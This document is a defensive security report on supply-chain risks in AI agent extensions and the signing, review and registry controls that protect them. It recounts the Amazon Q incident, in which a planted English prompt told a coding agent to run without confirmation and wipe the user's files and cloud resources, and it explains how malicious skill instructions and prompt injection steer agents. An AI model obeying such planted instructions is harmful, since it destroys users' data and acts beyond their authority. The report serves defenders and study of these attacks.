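# Supply-chain risks in AI tool extensions: signing, marketplace review and the distribution of agent instructions

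## What an agent extension contains and how software supply chains are protected

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or editing files. An agent extension is any installable package that adds instructions, settings, tools or code to an agent. Many extensions come from strangers. A developer finds one in an online catalogue and installs it with a single command, and it changes how the agent behaves from then on. The software supply chain is the path from a package's author to the machine that uses it. Attackers favour this path because one altered package reaches everyone who installs it, and the software industry has built protections along it. Agent extensions are distributed the same way, but much of their content is prose for a model to read and act on, and it is unclear which protections still work for that content.

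*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three generations of agent extensions. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to April 2024, let a model call a fixed list of operations on a remote service. The code ran on the plugin provider's servers, and every plugin had to pass a review before publication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, provided a common way to connect agents to tools. Its servers may run on the user's machine, and no review is mandatory. Agent Skills, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and released as an open standard that December, replaced the typed interface with a text file that anyone can write. Several dozen agent products have since adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Each new generation made extensions easier to write but, according to Li and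 colleagues, removed restrictions that had protected the user.

### The kinds of extension

An editor extension adds functions to a code editor such as Visual Studio Code. It contains a settings file and code that the editor runs. This report covers editor extensions when they add an agent to the editor or give new tools to one already there.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the protocol. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server advertises each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The code behind a tool can have the same flaws as any other code. The description creates a separate risk because the model takes it in as trusted context, so a server with faultless code can still steer an agent through the wording of its descriptions.

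A rules file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains only instructions. The agent reads it from the project folder at startup and treats its instructions as applying to all work there. The file comes with the project, so nobody needs to install it separately.

A skill is a folder of instructions, with optional scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research work, of which 154 include reference documents, 105 have files in a scripts folder, and only three consist of a single instruction file. Companies now publish skills to reach agents. According to *@skills* (2026), Amazon's cloud division maintains 138 official skills and Google 92. Skills appeal to providers because they can ship one command-line program and one skill to reach every agent that can run commands, without maintaining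 an MCP server for each. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a survey of five coding tools that documented eight ways to configure an agent. Skills were one of only two that all five tools supported.

A plugin bundles several of these things. In Microsoft's *Plugin Marketplace*, for instance, a user can import skills with one selection, and the accompanying MCP connections come preconfigured. Plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also contain hooks, which are commands in the agent's settings that run automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Hooks don't depend on the model to trigger them, which makes them much closer to conventional software than the instructions in the same bundle.

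### How an agent loads a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short header. The header must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. All other fields are optional, including a list of tools pre-approved for the skill. The header has no dedicated version field, but an author may put a version number in the free-form metadata. The format sets no rules for the body that follows the header.

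A complete and harmless SKILL.md can be ten lines long:

```
---
name: csv-summary
description: Summarises a CSV file. Use when the user asks what a table of data contains.
---
# CSV summary

1. If the user has not named a file, ask which one to summarise.
2. Run `python scripts/summarise.py FILE` and read the output.
3. If any column has gaps, read references/missing-values.md.
4. Report the number of rows, the columns and anything unusual.
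```

The agent reads a skill in stages, a design that Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* calls progressive disclosure. At startup, an ordinary program reads the header (lines 1 to 4) of every installed skill and puts its name and description in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. This takes about 100 tokens per skill, a token being a word or piece of a word. The body stays on disk. When the user asks what is in a sales file, the model compares the request with the descriptions and, if it judges this skill relevant, reads all of SKILL.md. The specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens for this second stage. In the last stage, the model uses reference files and scripts only as the work requires. In the example, it would open the note on missing values only if the sales file had gaps. Anthropic's own example is a skill for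 PDF documents that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, so that the model reads them only when there is a form to fill.

A computer executes none of the ten lines directly. A parser extracts the two header fields, and the model interprets the description and everything in the body. The command in line 8 runs only if the model reads the line, decides to comply and issues the command. The computer then executes the script exactly as written. As Li and colleagues point out, the script's source code does not normally enter the model's context, only its output. Neither the model nor the computer therefore processes the whole skill, and a harmful step may be in the text or in the code.

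Agents load skills in different ways. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode has a dedicated tool for loading skills, while in Pi the model opens the file with its ordinary reading tool. Pi and Mistral Vibe load skills from a project folder only after the user has marked the project as trusted. Some loaders also run code when they load a skill, and *skills registry threat models* (2026) treats this as a separate risk.

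The choice of a skill is also less certain than the choice of a program library, which a programmer names explicitly. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) stress that the model selects skills probabilistically and that no compiler checks the selection. A skill with a vague description may never load, and no error message will appear. *Skill Roulette* cites a sample from public repositories in which 26.4% of skills had no description that an agent could use for selection.

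### Prompt injection and installed instructions

Prompt injection occurs when text reaches a model as data and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a request, in invisible type, for the user's saved passwords. If the agent sends them, the page's author has taken over part of the user's authority. Yang and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that the agent has to process, and list it among the weaknesses of deployed agents.

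Li and colleagues compare language models to databases, which once had a similar problem. A parameterised database query sends the command and the user's input through separate channels, so the input can never be executed as part of the command. Language models lack this separation because they receive both as one stream of text. Defences against prompt injection try to restore it, for example by marking a web page as untrusted and training the model to ignore instructions inside it.

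When users install a skill, they choose to let its text direct the agent, and the agent is supposed to obey it. This leaves no boundary between data and instructions to restore. The skill's instructions enter the context with the same standing as the system prompt, and nothing marks them as untrusted. An attacker who writes a skill therefore doesn't need to trick the agent into treating data as instructions. A filter that looks for commands may catch something useful in a web page, but it would flag every legitimate SKILL.md too, since a skill consists of commands.

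A skill's instructions also need to serve the purpose for which the user installed it, and this is much harder to check. A line that uploads the finished report to an outside address is proper in a skill for publishing reports, but the same line would be theft in the CSV skill above. The only stated purpose to check the instructions against is the description, which the same author wrote, and Li and colleagues observe that no mechanism verifies that the body keeps to it. Such a mechanism could not easily work, because a sentence or two of description is seldom precise enough to settle whether a given step belongs.

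The distinction is not always clear. Many researchers, including Li and colleagues, also use "prompt injection" for malicious instructions written into the skill itself. A benign skill can also lead an agent to a web page that contains an ordinary prompt injection. Consent also varies in degree. Someone who downloads a project to look at its code has hardly chosen to have an agent follow the rules file inside it, and few people who install an MCP server read its tool descriptions.

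### How many skills there are

A registry is a service that stores extensions and serves them for installation, and a marketplace is a registry with search and listings. In practice, people use these words for different kinds of services. ClawHub, the marketplace of the open-source agent OpenClaw, accepts uploads from authors. SkillsMP is an index that automatically collects skills from public repositories with at least two stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. The company Vercel operates skills.sh, which lists the public skills that people install through a particular command-line tool and ranks them by number of installations.

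ClawHub has the best-documented growth. The security firm Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* reports 2,857 skills in the firm's first scan and over 10,700 by 16 February 2026, 824 of them malicious. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) followed the marketplace from March to July and found that 63.25% of the skills listed in June dated from March and April, and that new listings had fallen to a fraction of their peak by May. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) gives rounded figures for the other large catalogues.

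| Collection | Date | Skills listed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | Koi |
| ClawHub | 20 March 2026 | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 14 July 2026 | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| SkillHub | May 2026 | over 80,000 | *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* |
| skills.sh | May 2026 | over 90,000 | *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* |
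| SkillNet | May 2026 | over 300,000 | *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* |
| SkillsMP | May 2026 | over 700,000 | *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* |

Adding these rows together would count many skills several times, since the indexes draw on the same repositories. The repositories hold far more skills than the indexes list. In July 2026 Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories, a count they consider a lower bound. Of these files, 1,877,981 had distinct contents and the remaining 50.5% were exact copies. Developers normally reuse a skill by copying its folder from one repository to another, without using a registry or package manager.

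### The stages of a software supply chain

For ordinary software the chain has seven stages, each with its customary control.

1. The author writes the package and accepts changes from contributors, and the customary control is review of each change by a second person.
2. The release pipeline turns source files into a finished package, and it can issue a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced that package.
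3. The registry stores the package and serves it to users, and its operator scans uploads for malware.
4. A cache or mirror keeps copies closer to the users, who detect an altered copy by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with the one that the registry published.
5. The client installs the package on the user's machine, where pinning fixes the installation to one exact version or hash.
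6. An update replaces the installed version with a newer one, and a cooldown, a waiting period before the client accepts a new release, gives other people time to notice a bad one.
7. Removal withdraws a harmful package from the registry, and a public advisory warns those who already have it.

Several operators have applied these controls to skills. ClawHub, a skill registry, hashes every uploaded skill and looks up the hash in the database of VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service (The Hacker News, *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026). If the hash is unknown, VirusTotal analyses the contents, and ClawHub then approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks the download. ClawHub repeats the scan daily. Azure's *Plugin Marketplace* pins each installation to one commit, a recorded state of the source repository, and users update manually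 unless they turn on automatic updates.

A skill copied by hand gets none of this. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, cite a complaint from Claude Code users that copied skills lose their original repository, path and version, so nobody can tell where a copy came from or whether it is out of date. Names are little help, because 58.73% of the 1.43 million skills in the study share a name with another. Ordinary packages also declare the other packages they need. A lockfile records the exact versions, and a software bill of materials lists all the components for later checking. The skill format has no standard place to declare dependencies, so they are scattered through instructions and scripts. Jia and colleagues wrote an analyser to recover them and found that 15.48% of skills depend on software packages and 22.25% on external services. Of the packages from npm,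 the main JavaScript registry, 71.87% came in only through another skill, so someone reading the first skill would not see them.

Better tooling could fill most of these gaps, since a hash, a pin or a signature works on any sequence of bytes, including a SKILL.md file. Review and scanning are harder to extend to instructions because they depend on working out what the content will do. That can be difficult for code too, but the machine at least executes what the reviewer read. The effect of an instruction also depends on the model that reads it, the user's request and whatever else is in the context. Li and colleagues therefore extend their account of a skill's life beyond installation to include execution, when the same approved text may lead to different actions on different days.

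## Publishing: who can change the instructions before release

Registries and users can protect an extension only after its publisher releases it. If an intruder alters it before then, the registry will hash, scan and distribute the altered version as genuine. Security at this stage depends on who can change the text and who must review changes before they go out.

### How a change becomes a release

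Most extensions developed in public are kept in a repository on GitHub or a similar site. A contributor proposes a change as a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove. A maintainer, someone with permission to alter the repository, reads it and merges it into the main branch. A build service then runs the tests and packs the files into the package that users install. Finally, a person or the build service uses a publishing credential to upload the package to a registry.

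Review protects the source from a bad change if nobody can write to the main branch without it. The build should ensure that the package contains exactly what the reviewers saw. The registry uses a credential to check that the upload comes from the publisher. According to Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions*, this credential can be a personal access token on the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, which is a long string that a program sends instead of a password.

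Anyone who copies a token can use it, and the damage depends on what the token permits. A token with write access to the repository lets a thief put a change on the main branch and wait for the project's build service to release it. A publishing token lets the thief upload a finished package directly, leaving no trace in the repository. Visual Studio Code updates extensions automatically by default, so a malicious version uploaded with one stolen publishing token can reach everyone who has the extension installed.

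### The Amazon Q compromise of July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. An intruder put instructions to wipe the user's machine into an official release of its Visual Studio Code extension, which had over 964,000 installations at the time, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025).

The intruder got in through an automatic build. AWS (2025) explained in *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* that its build service could run code from a stranger's pull request while holding a GitHub token in the same environment's memory. The intruder submitted such a pull request, dumped the memory and extracted the token. A read-only token for a public repository would have been of little use, but this one also let its holder commit code, which is why AWS called it "inappropriately scoped" in bulletin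 AWS-2025-015, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

Security researchers at Zenity Labs traced the next steps through public GitHub records in *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. On the evening of 13 July, a user called lkmanka58 made two commits twenty minutes apart. The first put the harmful text into a spare file in the scripts folder. The second changed the packaging script on the main branch so that production builds, but not test builds, would fetch that file and unpack it over one of the extension's source files. On 17 July AWS released version 1.84.0, and its release process automatically included the intruder's code.

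In the spare file, the intruder had replaced a harmless debugging command with one that started Amazon Q's command-line agent. Two options made the agent trust all its tools and run without asking the user anything. The rest of the command was a prompt in English. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt's goal was to return the machine to "a near-factory state" and erase both its files and the user's cloud resources. The prompt also told the agent to keep running until it had finished, clear directories with shell commands and delete cloud resources through AWS's command-line program.

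AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from executing and that no customer environment had changed. The security firm Wiz reports in *CodeBreach* that the payload did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The intruder told 404 Media that the defect was deliberate and that the aim was to expose AWS's "security theater". In all three accounts, a fault in the payload, rather than AWS's release controls, prevented the damage.

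AWS removed the downloader on 18 July in a change that three people reviewed. It released version 1.85.0 early the next morning, about 31 hours after 1.84.0. It also revoked the token and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution. On 23 July, after 404 Media's story appeared that day, AWS published a bulletin urging customers to update because existing installations still contained the code.

The intruder claimed to have obtained the credentials through a pull request in late June, but Zenity Labs found no activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that month and could not establish how the second commit reached the main branch. AWS now advises customers not to build pull requests from untrusted contributors automatically, and to remove write permissions that a build doesn't need. Either precaution would have blocked the route the intruder described. Requiring approval for every commit to the main branch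 would probably have worked too, since a reviewer would easily notice a packaging script that downloads a replacement source file.

Small errors can defeat these precautions. In August 2025 Wiz examined four other AWS repositories that restricted automatic builds to approved users. The filter accepted any user whose numeric GitHub ID contained an approved ID, instead of requiring an exact match. GitHub issues roughly 200,000 new IDs a day, so a longer number containing any given six-digit ID comes up about every five days. Wiz obtained a matching ID by timing 200 automated account registrations. It then submitted a genuine bug fix with a hidden payload and extracted a token with administrator rights over AWS's widely used JavaScript library. The memory protection that AWS had added after the Amazon Q attack did not cover one process. AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours, found no sign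 that anyone else had exploited them, and confirmed the four affected repositories in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026).

### Why code checks can miss a paragraph of English

A conventional program that wipes a disk has to contain a call to a deletion function and the paths to delete, and reviewers and malware scanners know to look for these. The code in the Amazon Q payload only started another program and passed it a string, and the line it replaced had also started a program. A compiler accepts a string regardless of its content. The agent would have generated the destructive commands only later, when it worked out how to reach its goal with the developer's own permissions.

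A search for suspicious words might have caught this prompt because it named the tools to use. It would be less likely to catch a request to make the computer "as good as new", which an agent might carry out in much the same way. Itay Ravia of Aim Security described the problem to SC Media as "free-text validation" and argued for safeguards inside the agent that still work when an extension has been compromised.

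The case does not show whether code checks can catch such a change, because AWS's bulletins did not describe which automated checks version 1.84.0 had passed, and the intruder had taken care to keep the text out of test builds. The downloader and the two options that removed the agent's restraints were ordinary code, and a simple rule could flag those options. A skill offers fewer such clues. If an intruder adds a fifth step to a four-step SKILL.md, the whole change is prose, like the text around it.

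### Leaked publishing tokens at Open VSX

Someone who steals a publishing token can release a changed extension without going through the project's own release process, which the Amazon Q intruder had to use. In 2025, Wiz's *Dismantling a Critical Supply Chain Risk in VSCode Extension Marketplaces* reported more than 550 working secrets exposed in over 500 extensions on Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX. Open VSX is a registry that the non-profit Eclipse Foundation runs for editors compatible with Visual Studio Code, including Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity. More than 100 of the secrets were tokens for publishing on Microsoft's marketplace, covering extensions with over 85,000 installations. More than 30 were Open VSX tokens, covering extensions with over 100,000 installations.

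Anyone could read the secrets without breaking in, because an extension package is a compressed folder that anyone can open, and publishers had packed hidden settings files into it by mistake. Over the year, Wiz saw more secrets leak through the configuration files of AI tools, including mcp.json, which tells an agent how to reach its MCP servers, and .cursorrules, a rules file for Cursor. Much of the exposed user base came from colour themes. Nothing technical prevents the next version of a theme from including code, though people tend to regard themes as safe because they contain none.

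In its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the Eclipse Foundation confirmed that attackers had used some of the leaked tokens to publish malicious extensions in a campaign known as GlassWorm. Koi, which reported the campaign, had described a self-propagating worm with 35,800 downloads. The foundation disputed both points, arguing that bots and the attackers' own promotional tricks had inflated the count and that the malware stole developers' credentials but did not spread by itself. The foundation's account lowers the estimated number of victims, but each stolen credential could still let the attackers publish malicious code through another extension.

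The foundation revoked the affected tokens, removed the known malicious extensions and declared the incident closed on 21 October. It worked with Microsoft's security response team to design a recognisable token prefix, so that automated searches can find leaked tokens. It also promised shorter default token lifetimes, faster revocation and scanning at publication. Wiz had direct evidence that expiry helps, because many Microsoft tokens that leaked in 2023 had since expired, while in several cases an Open VSX token in the same place still worked.

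According to Security Boulevard's *Security at Scale* (2026), by March 2026 Open VSX had introduced checks before publication for embedded secrets, malware and names that imitate other extensions, and its administrators could revoke a user's token on suspicion. The secret scan can stop a publisher from releasing a token inside an extension. If a thief does get a token, the malicious upload carries a valid credential, so the remaining checks have to recognise the malicious content itself.

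The Open VSX registry automatically builds and publishes a list of popular extensions, and this system had a weakness similar to the one at AWS. The *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* disclosed that the system had run other people's build scripts without properly isolating them from a token that could publish new versions under any publisher's name.

### Stronger credentials and who requires them

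Two-factor login protects an account whose password someone has stolen by asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It does little to protect a publishing token, which is designed to let a program upload a package when no person is there to enter a code. Someone who steals the token can therefore upload a package without logging in.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. If the Amazon Q intruder did take the token in late June, a one-hour token would have expired well before 13 July.

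Publishing through a build system, often called trusted publishing, means the author has no long-lived token to leave in a settings file. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced it for npm in July 2025. The author tells npm which automated workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build system confirms the workflow's identity through the OpenID Connect standard, and npm accepts a short-lived credential specific to that workflow. npm also attaches a provenance attestation. Trusted publishing would have prevented leaks like those at Open VSX, but it would not have stopped the Amazon Q release, because the malicious commit went through the publisher's legitimate pipeline.

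The main registries for editor extensions do not require publishers to use short-lived credentials. Microsoft recommends them, issued through its identity service, Entra, but still accepts personal access tokens. In *Retirement of Global Personal Access Tokens in Azure DevOps* (2025), it announced that it would disable "global" tokens, which work across every organisation that a user can access. It has since moved the date from 1 December 2026 to 27 January 2027. A MongoDB work ticket proposes moving the company's extension to Entra before the old tokens stop working. Individuals may find the switch harder. A developer writing for Classmethod (2026) judged token-free publishing impractical for someone using a personal account with GitHub's build service, and noted that npm already offered a token-free option.

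According to the *Open VSX Registry Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, Open VSX publishers log in through GitHub, link an Eclipse account and sign a publisher agreement. These steps tie uploads to an account and a legal agreement, but the upload program still authenticates with a personal access token. Whether a second factor protects the login depends on GitHub and the user's settings there, just as it depends on the Microsoft account at the other marketplace.

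Many skills have no publishing credential. On an index such as SkillsMP, anyone who can write to the source repository can publish, and merging a change releases it. The same may be largely true of xAI's official plugin marketplace, which is a GitHub repository. xAI's GitHub page showed 384 open pull requests for it in September 2026. This kind of distribution relies on the security of the maintainer's GitHub account and the rules for the main branch in place of a registry's upload controls.

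### Instructions that change on a vendor's servers

A compromised package at least has a version number, and AWS could publish a hash that identified version 1.84.0. Vendors also keep instructions, most importantly the system prompt, on their own servers and can change them for every user at once without releasing a new version. The operator of a remotely hosted MCP server can change its tool descriptions in the same way.

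In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the person had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, but did not name the person or explain how the change got through.

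xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not modify a prompt without review, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock. The second measure deals with the cause. Publication lets outsiders notice a change after the event, if the published text is the text in use.

That condition failed within two months. On 7 July an update to related code brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic replies, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the developer Simon Willison noted that a sentence xAI blamed for the behaviour appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. He attributed such gaps to a manual publishing process and urged xAI to update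 the repository automatically at each deployment. The repository worked well when xAI corrected Grok's prompts later that month, and Willison (2025) could link to the individual commits. As of September 2026, xAI had last updated it on 18 November 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main products. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps but omits the descriptions of the tools available to the model. This is a significant omission for agents, because tool descriptions also steer their actions. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but the measure that the institute quotes does not mention a public log of later changes.

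In the July incident, xAI's engineers changed code, and the change altered the instructions that Grok received. A control that checks only the prompt file would have missed it. This suggests numbering and hashing the complete text that reaches the model after the software has assembled it, and treating any change to that text as a new release. The hash would have to exclude parts that vary between requests, such as the date or the conversation, or every request would count as a release.

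Deployment would then produce the changelog automatically, so no employee would have to remember to copy a file. The changelog should show the old and new wording side by side. Anthropic publishes its prompts as a page of text, so Willison (2026) had to convert that page into an artificial commit history to see what had changed between two versions of Claude.

Choosing a reviewer is harder, because reading the text may not reveal its effect. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to limit the length of the model's messages. The line came with an ordinary product release, and nobody had tampered with it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which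 showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also adds a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable. The tests can reveal side effects that neither the writer nor the reviewer foresaw, but a second person must still judge whether a sentence is authorised and serves the user, the check that failed at xAI in May. Anthropic can run these tests because it controls both the prompt and the models. Someone writing a skill that several dozen agent products can load would have to repeat them for each product and model.

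## Signing: what a signature proves about instructions

After a publisher releases an extension, other parties store and distribute it, and an intruder at any of them could change it. A digital signature lets users check that their copy is the one the signer approved. In October 2026, attackers put a tampered copy of a widely used coding agent into an editor's marketplace. A signature check can expose such a swap if the editor runs the check and rejects packages that fail.

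### Signing a skill folder step by step

SHA-256, the usual hash function, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A skill is a folder, so the publisher first needs one hash that covers all its files.

1. The publisher's signing tool hashes each file.
2. The tool lists the file names with their hashes, sorts the list so that every machine produces the same order, and hashes the list.
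3. It combines this last hash with a private key, a number that only the publisher knows. The result is the signature.
4. The publisher releases the folder and the signature. Users obtain the matching public key through a separate channel, so that someone who alters the folder cannot replace the key too.
5. The user's tool recomputes all the hashes from the files it received.
6. The tool uses the public key to compare the signature with the recomputed hash.

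As a toy example, suppose a skill has two files: SKILL.md contains "save the report" and values.md contains "flag gaps". The toy hash numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26. Starting with a total of zero, it multiplies the total by 7 for each letter, adds the letter's number and keeps the last three digits. This gives 584 for SKILL.md and 241 for values.md. Applying the same rule to the digits of the two hashes listed in order, 584241, gives 742 for the folder.

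The publisher signs with a miniature version of RSA, a long-established signature method. The private key is 47, and the public key consists of 23 and 1,147. The publisher raises 742 to the 47th power, divides by 1,147 and keeps the remainder, 864, as the signature. Anyone can raise 864 to the 23rd power and divide by 1,147, and the remainder is again 742. Suppose an intruder changes "save" to "send".

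| | Original folder | Altered folder |
|---|---|---|
| Text of SKILL.md | save the report | send the report |
| Hash of SKILL.md | 584 | 957 |
| Hash of values.md | 241 | 241 |
| Hash of the list | 742 | 796 |
| Value recovered from the signature | 742 | 742 |
| Verification | succeeds | fails |

To make the signature match again, the intruder would need a signature for 796, which requires the private key. Anyone could work out the key in this example, because 1,147 is only 31 times 37, but real keys are far too large for that. Real lists also include the file names, which this example leaves out, so renaming a file breaks the signature too.

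The user's tool has to hash everything in the folder, including files that the publisher's list doesn't mention. Otherwise an intruder could add a reference file for the agent to read without changing the signed ones. Exact comparison also catches changes that a human reader would miss, such as invisible characters, but harmless changes fail too. If a program converts the line endings in SKILL.md from Windows to Unix format, the signature no longer matches even though the words are the same.

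### Publisher signatures, registry signatures and provenance

A valid signature is informative only if the user knows who made it and what the signer could check. A publisher signature, made by the package's author, shows who released the package and that it has not changed since. A registry signature shows that the package is the one the registry accepted. If a thief uploads a malicious version with a stolen publishing token, as happened at Open VSX in 2025, a registry that signs every accepted upload will sign that one too. Checking for the publisher's signature would expose the malicious version, unless the thief had also stolen the signing key.

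A provenance attestation contains the package's hash and names the source repository, the commit and the build process that produced it. The build service normally signs it, so users don't have to trust the author's description of the build. They can then reject a package that didn't come from the project's official repository and workflow. Many skills have no build, since publishing one can mean copying a folder. For these, the commit is the useful part of the attestation.

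### Sigstore: short-lived certificates and a public log

A publisher who signs with a permanent private key has to guard it for years, and a thief can sign with it until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a permanent key. The signing tool creates a new key pair, and the author or an automated workflow logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the new public key to that identity. The tool signs the package, records the signature in a public log called Rekor and discards the private key.

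The certificate expires within minutes, long before most users install the package, so their tools check that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid. The log is append-only, so its operator cannot remove or rewrite an entry without being noticed. Publishers can monitor the log for signatures in their name that they don't recognise, which are often the first sign of a stolen account.

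Anyone with an account, including an attacker, can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so the user's tool must compare the identity in the certificate with the one expected for the package. Users of haiku.skills, a library for loading skills, list the email addresses or GitHub workflows they trust, according to its documentation, *Signing and verification*.

### SLSA: how far to trust a build

Provenance is only as reliable as the system that generates it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, grades that system. At level 1, the publisher supplies provenance that may be unsigned, so it helps people find mistakes, but anyone could forge it. Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted service, which must sign the provenance. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key inaccessible to the commands a project runs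 during its build.

The Amazon Q attack of 2025 shows why isolation matters, since code from a stranger's pull request could read a token in the build environment's memory. However, SLSA's build levels cover only the build. If an intruder gets a harmful instruction onto the main branch, a level 3 service will package it and accurately record where it came from. A separate source track covers the repository's controls, and its highest level requires a second person to review each change. The source track is more relevant to a skill, which may have nothing to build.

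### The Update Framework: separate keys and protection against old versions

A signature on an old release stays valid after the publisher has replaced that release. Suppose version 1.3 of a skill tells the agent to run a script with a known security hole, and version 1.4 removes that line. An attacker who controls a mirror can keep serving 1.3 with its genuine signature, and an ordinary signature check will pass. Storing the signature file inside the skill's folder doesn't prevent this, because the old folder and signature still match.

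The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, deals with this by dividing the signing among four roles:

- The root role lists the keys for all the other roles. Several people hold its keys offline, and a set number of them must sign together.
- The targets role signs the hashes of the packages, and can delegate part of that work to individual publishers.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version of each metadata file, so that a mirror cannot combine new files with old ones.
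- The timestamp role signs a short-lived pointer to the latest snapshot and renews it frequently.

A TUF client stores the highest version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones. It also rejects an expired timestamp, so an attacker cannot keep serving last month's metadata. A new user has no stored version numbers and relies on the expiry date alone.

The timestamp key has to be on a connected server, where it is most likely to be stolen. Someone who steals it along with the snapshot key can hide new releases for a while, but can't make clients accept a package that the targets role never signed. Separating the keys matters most when an intruder breaks into the machine that serves the files, as happened at Cursor.

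### The Cursor marketplace compromise of October 2026

Cursor is a code editor built on Visual Studio Code, with its own marketplace for extensions. The attack on it began at Fireworks AI, which runs open AI models for developers and had an access key from Cursor. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks reported that a cloud provider hosting its research and development machines had a security problem on 23 October. Attackers used it the next day to enter Fireworks' development systems and take customers' data. Uber and Notion also lost data in the breach.

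Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* lays out the rest of the chain:

1. With Cursor's key, the attacker copied the contents of a read-only storage bucket that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. The bucket held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode.
2. Some of those records contained credentials that nobody had redacted. They let the attacker into online services that Cursor used internally, which held archived code, support data and further credentials that customers had sent to support staff.
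3. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache from which Cursor's marketplace served its downloads.

TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor's monitoring had by then detected the unusual activity, and that the company had revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. But the attackers already had a credential that let them publish to the marketplace.

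According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the tampered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time (roughly 11 hours) and reached at most 5,000 users. The notice named version 2.1.313, and Cursor later added 2.1.312 (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Both versions carried Anthropic's genuine extension identifier, so users saw what looked like a normal update from a known publisher.

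Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes the change, which the security firm Phorion analysed. The attackers added a block of JavaScript to the front of the extension's main file and left the rest looking like the standard product. The block ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It added the attackers' key to the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH, a standard protocol for remote access, and opened a tunnel to their server. It also sent them details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials.

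The extension needed administrator rights to turn on the SSH service, which it lacked on most Windows and macOS machines, and the code also contained errors. Cursor concluded that the remote login would have failed except in highly unusual circumstances. Phorion was more cautious, because a Mac was open to the attackers if its user had already enabled remote login.

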